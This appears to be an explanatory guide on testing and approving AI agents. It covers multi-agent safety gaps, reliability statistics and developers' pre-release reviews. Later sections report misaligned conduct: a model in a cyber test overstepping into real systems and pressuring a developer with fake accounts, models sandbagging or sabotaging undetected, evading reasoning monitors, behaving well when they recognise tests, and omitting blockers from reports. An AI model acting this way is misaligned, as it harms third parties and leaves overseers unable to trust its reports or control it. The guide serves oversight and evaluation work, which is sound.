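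Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay $50 every ten seconds. If staff need four minutes to stop it, the retailer loses $1,200. The daily cap of $2,000 would stop the payments after 40 refunds, or just under seven minutes, even if nobody noticed. A pause that takes ten minutes would save no money, so the council would know that it was relying on the cap.

### Why groups of agents need their own tests

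Suppose the retailer replaces its agent with three: one reads customers' messages, one looks up orders and one sends emails. Each could meet Meta's rule on its own. But if they pass text to each other, an instruction hidden in a message could travel through all three and cause them to email out another customer's address. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking at the design stage how the permissions of several agents may combine. The permission table should therefore also show the group's combined permissions.

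Groups of agents can also fail without an attacker. The World Economic Forum lists deadlock, in which agents wait for each other indefinitely, and livelock, in which they stay busy but make no progress. Under Singapore's framework, organisations should test both individual agents and the whole system before deployment, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The retailer would therefore plant an injection in one agent's input to see how far it spreads, switch off one agent during a case, and check that a single command stops all the agents.

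A group of agents may also handle safety worse than a single agent, even if they all run on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message each other. The researchers used five Anthropic models and usually ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

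In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

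Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's result on one job therefore poorly predicted its result on another.

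The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to someone else. Coders kept to their own modules, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program. When teams noticed harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

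That analysis has a weakness, because an AI model labelled these behaviours with access to each run's final result. The link was also weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis job, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. It did the same for the news recommender, except that Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. The lead alone helped with some models, and the specification alone helped less.

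Several more obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. These included having agents review each other's work, sometimes with explicit instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis job with the two most capable models.

The study covers only Anthropic's models and mostly jobs with conflicting goals, so the size of the gap may not apply to a team that processes refunds. But a council can still make the same comparison by asking for results from one agent and from the team on identical cases. If the single agent does the job well enough, the retailer may not need a team. The council can also ask which agent must check the finished work and whether that agent has the authority to correct it.

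## How much testing is enough to approve an agent

Competence and security tests mostly produce a count, such as 285 correct decisions in 300 runs or no leaked addresses in 500. It is easy to read too much into these counts, but you can judge them with arithmetic that needs only a calculator.

### Errors over many steps

If the steps of a job are independent, an agent's chance of finishing without an error is the product of its chances of getting each step right. For n steps that each go right with probability p, that is p^n. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To do so 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.5% of its steps right.

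Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. If the refund agent mistypes an order number, the order system finds nothing and the agent can try again without doing any harm. In other jobs one error leads to more, because agents change the systems they work in and build on their own earlier results, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The council should therefore rely on the measured success rate for whole jobs. The formula is more useful for judging a proposal to lengthen a job. Five more steps at 95% each would cut the 36% success rate to 28%.

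### Success once and success every time

Two similar-looking measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 75% success rate has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). The pass@k measure suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. The refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so its council needs pass^k. Consistency also matters for fairness between customers with the same claim, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that inconsistent approvals or denials erode trust.

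An agent's pass@20 (at least one success in 20 attempts) can be far higher than its pass^20 (success in all 20). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 simulated business tasks, each of which every agent attempted 20 times. Kimi-K3 had a pass@20 of 93.89% and a pass^20 of 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.31%, but second on pass^20, at 46.89%, just behind Claude Opus 5.

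An agent's average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k, the chance that it succeeds at a task k times in a row, because pass^k also depends on how the success rate varies between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of all attempts. If its success rate is 90% on every task, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If it always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the other half, pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8) / 2, or about 58%. If it always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and never at the tenth, pass^8 is 90%.

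In this example, a pass^8 well above 43% would show the council that failures cluster in certain tasks. The team can look for those tasks and perhaps exclude them, as the retailer did with damaged goods. If failures are spread evenly over all tasks, there is nothing to exclude, so the organisation needs to check every run.

Failures can cluster heavily on certain tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one group of tasks. The team should still inspect such cases before blaming the agent because, according to Anthropic, a task is usually faulty when a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts.

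To estimate either measure, the team runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, s. It then considers every possible group of k runs out of the n. The share of groups in which every run succeeded estimates pass^k, and the share with at least one success estimates pass@k. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and zero wherever there are too few runs to choose from:

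- pass^k ≈ C(s, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

The team calculates this for each task and then averages over the tasks. The estimate for a single task is erratic when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, although 0.8^8 is 16.8%. One more success would raise the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%.

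Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the group method is still right on average, whereas raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a figure that is too high on average. The pass^20 scores in *One Success Isn't Reliability* were calculated the second way, so they are probably somewhat too high.

### More cases or more repeats

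A report of 400 runs could describe 400 different cases or 20 cases repeated 20 times each. Milletarì and Kundu simulated the second arrangement and got an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, so the margin of error was about 14 points either way. Treating the 400 runs as separate cases gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

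The average is uncertain because cases differ in difficulty and the same case can turn out differently on each run. Repeats reduce only the second source of uncertainty, while new cases reduce both. With a budget of 2,000 runs, the retailer learns more about next month's customers from 400 cases run five times each than from 40 cases run fifty times each. It still needs some repeats, because pass^k depends on them. The council should ask for both numbers. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often base an agent's score on a single run and too rarely report how many runs they made.

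### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share f of cases. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − f, so the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − f)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot rule out, the 95% upper bound:

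f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended 3/n to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a given complication.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures a month in 20,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
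| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

If the refund agent gets through 300 test cases without a mistake, its failure rate could still be close to 1%. That would mean about 90 failures a month at the retailer's present volume of about 9,000 requests, and about 200 at 20,000 requests. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs are too few to show it. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

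*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a release gate of this kind for robot skills, which required each skill to complete 100 test episodes without a safety abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time passes such a gate 37% of the time. The researchers ran four rejected skills on 300 new layouts each, and one that had failed the gate because of a single abort did not abort at all. Another skill passed the gate but later aborted in use. With 100 episodes, the gate could stop very unsafe skills but could not reliably separate good ones from slightly unsafe ones.

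Even official guidance can get these numbers wrong. IMDA states in a footnote to its starter kit that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

The bound also uses only the test runs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and to include what people already know about the risk. This argument works well for the refund agent's card check, because engineers can read the code that takes the card number from the order, which gives them much better grounds for trusting it than 300 clean runs would. The argument is weaker for the agent's judgement of a customer's story, where prior knowledge may just be the builders' optimism.

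### When the grader makes mistakes

An AI grader misses some failures and wrongly flags some good runs. When failures are rare, the false flags can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are failures. A grader that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 good runs produces 90 correct flags and 198 false ones. The measured failure rate is then 2.88%, when the true rate is 1%.

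To correct the figure, subtract the false-flag rate from the reported rate, then divide by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, the formula gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents it in this form. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. The team finds the two grader rates by having people label a sample of runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also explains how to calculate a confidence interval for the result, and the council should ask to see that interval.

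When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate. The same reported failure rate of 2.88% would imply a true rate of 0.4% if the real false-flag rate were 2.5%, but 1.6% if it were 1.5%. To estimate a 2% false-flag rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 3,000 good runs, and few teams label that many. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs of review comments that people had judged different. With so few pairs, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure also becomes unstable if the grader is weak, because the formula's denominator is then small.

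For rare failures, it is simpler to have people check every flagged run. Reading 288 runs at five minutes each takes 24 hours. The reviewers would confirm 90 failures, and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 100 failures in total. The team then needs only the catch rate, which it can measure by giving the grader known failures.

Reviewers cannot estimate an agent's failure rate from a report of zero failures unless they know what share of failures the grader catches. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI grader of live transaction agents caught only about one in five of the failure patterns that people had identified, and in one batch it reported no failures. If a grader caught one in five failed runs, 300 runs without a flag could not rule out a true failure rate of about 5%, compared with about 1% if it caught every failure.

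### Where the formulas break down

These formulas assume that the test cases are independent draws from the same mix the agent will meet at work. Test suites often break that assumption. Suppose the retailer's 300 runs consist of 30 customer messages, each in ten slightly different wordings. If the agent handles all ten versions of a message the same way, the suite contains only 30 independent cases, and zero failures would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%.

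Live cases may also differ from the tests. A suite drawn from spring and summer orders contains no Christmas rush or courier strike. More runs of the same cases would narrow the margin of error but would not add the missing ones. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 among ordinary messages offers little protection against attackers, because a fraudster who finds one message that fools the agent will send it again and share it. Attackers can also build on partial success. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analysed a harmful four-step task in which an agent had tried each step ten times and failed every time. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, one can conclude from these results with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over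 as many as 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

That calculation holds only if the chance of success at each step is no higher in real use than in the tests, which the tests cannot confirm. Still, the difference between 169 and 10 is a good reason to make attackers start again, for example by clearing the agent's memory between messages and passing a case to staff after one blocked request.

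The more a team tunes an agent on one test suite, the less reliable a pass on that suite becomes. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If engineers test ten versions that are all equally flawed, the chance that at least one gets a clean record is 99%. Fixing the exact cases that failed makes the results even less reliable, because the suite then becomes a list of problems the team has already solved. The final test should therefore use cases withheld from the engineers, and the council should ask how many versions the team tried. If the agent fails the final test, the next version needs new cases.

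### Setting the pass marks

IMDA agrees that organisations should set pass marks before testing, but lets them revise the marks afterwards with proper justification, such as having added a safeguard later in the process. The council should record both the old mark and the reason for the change.

Using one pass mark for everything would be a mistake. Litmus, a testing service that GovTech built for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% safe responses. On the full set, a chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. Litmus therefore treats the most serious cases separately, and even one failure among them calls for investigation, whatever the total score. IMDA calls such absolute requirements hard gates and reserves them for severe or irreversible harm. For other failures, it suggests comparing the agent with people, similar products or its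 previous version.

The retailer's council could start with the harm from each kind of failure, decide how often it can tolerate it, and work back to the number of runs:

| Failure | Tolerable rate | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear email | 5% | At most 8 in 300 cases |
| Wrong refund below $50 | No higher than the clerks' rate | No more errors than clerks on the same 400 cases, with the margin of error reported |
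| Announcing a refund that was not paid | 1% | None in 300 cases |
| Paying another card or revealing another customer's data | None | None in any test, and software that blocks it whatever the model requests |

The first mark is 8 failures because, with 8 or fewer out of 300, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below 5%. An agent whose true failure rate was somewhat above 5% could easily have only 15 failures, exactly 5%, by luck. Similarly, an agent that scores 95% by getting 190 of 200 cases right has not shown that it beats clerks who score 93%, because its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

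Differences in the test set-up add to the uncertainty. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the computing resources moved scores on one coding benchmark by 6 percentage points. The retailer should therefore compare versions of its agent using the same computing resources.

A new version of an agent can improve on average and still get worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training. Its average success rate on banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but its observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops were probably due to chance, but a council should see the list of those tasks in case it includes one of the hard gates.

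IMDA also suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to reveal common faults but far too few for the last two rows of the table, because even after 200 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1.5%.

### What can replace more tests

Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases can cost more than the agent saves. At Bhardwaj's prices, the 30,000 runs needed would cost about $900 for a simple agent and $150,000 to $450,000 for a complex one. Having people spend five minutes reading each run would add 2,500 hours of work. A council can often reduce the harm a failure could cause for less than this testing would cost.

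**Limits** reduce the harm from each failure. The refund agent has a $2,000 daily cap, so it could lose at most $180,000 over its 90-day approval, and the daily check should stop the losses long before then. When a limit is enforced in code, reviewers can also run a small test of the code instead of a very large test of the agent.

**Staged release** produces evidence from real cases while few people are at risk. At 30 requests a day, the retailer's agent handles 2,700 in 90 days. If all went well, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to about 0.11%. If the true failure rate were 1%, there would be about 27 failures, costing at most $1,350 if all were wrong refunds of up to $50. This works only if someone checks the outcomes, because unnoticed failures would be counted as successes. It is also suitable only for harm that the retailer can repair, which excludes a leaked address.

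**Human approval** catches some of the agent's errors. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and clerks notice 80% of its errors, errors get through in 0.2% of cases. But clerks are most likely to miss errors that look plausible, so IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight. The retailer can add known bad refunds to the approval queue, with payment blocked, and count how many the clerks reject. IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so the council has to choose which cases people will review.

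*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a way to make that choice from pilot data. The organisation first sets the highest error rate it will accept among answers released without review, and the highest probability it will accept of choosing a rule that exceeds that rate. Experts then grade a sample of pilot answers, and the method tests several possible release rules at once. It selects the rule that meets the standard and should release the most answers automatically. The experts have to grade answers that each rule would release, because the error rate among those may differ from the agent's overall rate. The result holds only while live cases resemble the pilot.

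The retailer could use its pilot to decide whether to allow the unsupervised $200 limit that customer service originally wanted. About one claim in five is above $50, so clerks would approve about 540 of the agent's larger refunds in 90 days. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.56%. At full volume, with up to 60 such claims a day, that could mean one wrong refund every three days, costing up to about $2,000 a month. These estimates would be higher if the planted refunds showed that clerks miss errors. The finance director could then compare the possible loss with the cost of the clerks' time.

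## How AI developers review their own agents before release

The retailer's council knows who will use the refund agent, which systems it can reach and how much it can pay out, but an AI developer knows none of this about a new model. One customer may use the model to answer refund requests, and another may try to break into a hospital's network with it. The developer therefore has to consider what anyone could do with the model and whatever tools they connect to it. It also has to consider whether the model might act against its instructions, because every agent built on the model could have the same fault.

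The review starts before any customer sees the model, because the developer's own staff use it first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checks at three stages. During research, engineers keep the model in sandboxes. For internal use, they test its alignment, meaning how far it acts as its developers and users intend, and monitor it closely. For release to customers, they add protection against large-scale misuse. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

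### Who reviews and who decides

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have each published a framework that sets thresholds, the levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic also argues its case in periodic risk reports, most recently in its *Risk Report* (2026), from August.

| Developer | Framework | What triggers a review | Who reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
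| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Deployment of a frontier model; an updated model or a change in risk can trigger lighter tests | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026, amended since) | Internal deployment of a new model, and each periodic risk report | Internal risk staff, with outside reviewers for some reports | Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
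| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Test results that suggest a model is near a "critical capability level" | Safety staff, who write a case that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Early tests that suggest a high-risk capability | Staff who carry out a deeper capability assessment | Executive officers or their delegates |

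In all four cases, the company itself makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a committee of the foundation's board also sees material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the board of the Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes.

The frameworks change often, so a council that cites one should note the version. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing, and OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards.

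A framework also depends on the people who apply it. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can read the framework but can't easily check how many people work on it.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a system could give serious help with severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. The test starts from a threshold. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, and defines Critical as capability that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. According to OpenAI in August 2026, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a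 new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

The testers then switch off the safeguards, because otherwise they could not tell whether a model scored low because it was unable to do a task or because it refused to. A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to, and an attacker might find wording that gets round the refusal. The testers assess the safeguards separately.

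A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Testers can run an earlier model on the same tasks, or compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons uses the second kind of comparison, based on how much the model adds for a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because each new model might seem to add only a little if it were compared with last year's models.

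The last step is to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI uses tests that stand in for the real danger and sets performance levels for them in advance. A low score can help rule out the danger. Because a high score does not prove it, OpenAI then turns to slower evidence such as expert red teaming. In the past, when OpenAI still could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as if it had.

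An attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, so pass@k measures the danger better than pass^k. A model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten can still be dangerous if each attempt takes little time or money.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded that the model had reached that level, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as in deployment.

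The release then depended on how well those safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker with eight different jailbreaks would have about an even chance that at least one worked. OpenAI also watches for misuse across conversations and has the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, which makes repeated attempts harder.

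This kind of test does not suit some dangers. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, as exploratory, and it expects monitoring after release to help more than testing before release.

### The UK institute's hardest network

The AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK government, ran a dangerous-capability test in 2026 using a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute describes the range as a company network with strong security controls. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, which had a weak path for models to find, this one had no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps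 helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

No person helped the models. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. As recently as April, it had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed against a small, weakly defended network.

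GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 independent runs on this network, so its true success rate there is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 repeat a single case. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the network was not easy for every capable model.

Three conditions limit what the result shows about real attacks. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result does not show what the public can do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching. A real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A setup error also gave the models some access they should have had to gain. Repeating the test without the error could show how much that access mattered.

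The institute says the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results are most relevant to the second half of the definition, which concerns a new attack on a hardened target from a stated goal. A test on one simulated network cannot show that a model can find flaws in "many" real critical systems. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published on December 1, about two weeks after the launch. By then OpenAI had already rated the model Critical, so for the public the test served as an outside check on a decision rather than a condition for release.

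### Tests for misaligned behaviour

Tests with the safeguards off can also show what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. In an earlier exercise, the UK institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

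One way developers test whether a model will overstep is to give it an ordinary job and an opportunity to do so. OpenAI tests its models in simulated workplaces and on the web, and looks for unauthorised transactions, lost data, excessive access and attempts to get round controls. GPT-6 Astra did these things much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers also test agents on tasks that resemble real work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as many times as Sol. This method covers far more situations than people could devise themselves, but it counts only the misbehaviour that the monitor detects.

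Developers also test the monitors by telling a model to misbehave and checking whether the monitors catch it. Many of these monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test (known as sandbagging) without its monitors detecting it, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

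The sandbagging result still weakens other evidence. If a model can underperform without detection, a low score on a dangerous-capability test rules out the capability less firmly. This is a problem even if Astra didn't underperform of its own accord, because the testers have lost one way of showing that it didn't.

Misaligned behaviour can also be undramatic. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, and fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. For ordinary customers, the omissions may be the most useful of these findings, since someone who receives a report that seems complete has no reason to look for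 a missing file.

### When a model recognises the test

The main weakness of these tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, so the results may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. It could do this without scheming, since training may have taught it to take extra care with certain kinds of task.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs than before of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. These findings make the improvement in the simulated workplaces hard to interpret, because the model may have become better behaved, better at spotting a simulated workplace, or both.

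The UK institute and Anthropic both examined the Mythos 5 incident and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that training improved, and the other is that the newer models realised they were being evaluated. Either would raise scores, so a better score alone cannot show which explanation is right.

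It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real company for part of a test, because it may then do things it would refuse to do if it knew the company was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. According to their test instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

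Testers can partly address the problem of models recognising tests. They can build tests from real work, which leaves fewer artificial clues. They can compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down. They can also keep monitoring after release, when the tasks are real. OpenAI now monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability.

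### Can a developer judge itself?

Developers have good reason to test their own models because they have the unreleased model, the training records and the logs of their staff's use, and can run tests months before an outsider could. They also publish unfavorable results. OpenAI rated its own model Critical before the UK institute published anything, and disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

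The best evidence on whether the developer's conclusions deserve trust comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's conclusions. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. It supports this with four claims: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the faults it knows about are unlikely to cause great harm, a severe and pervasive hidden fault is very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from many of the remaining faults.

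Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They reached that view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

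The reason for agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because an argument that rests on a model's limited capability stops holding as models improve. The developer then has to show that the model would not cause such harm or that the safeguards would stop it. METR found both of these parts of the argument weak, and the first is harder to prove when a model can recognize that it is being tested.

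Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the possibility of a veto can also make a reviewer cautious in ways that readers cannot detect.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated R&D. In November, METR published a second review with much wider access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out, so under its practice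 that finding might have been enough to count the threshold as crossed.

The wider access also had limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

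Anthropic has given outside reviewers more access than most companies would. In October 2026 it gave six staff from the outside evaluator METR company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

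Outside review can help a developer find incidents even before the reviewer reports anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. While gathering records to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

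Internal review only helps if someone submits the model to the reviewers. In 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI needed approval from their joint Deployment Safety Board before a major release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without that approval. His source, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had heard about the test from colleagues. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that a small test had included an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

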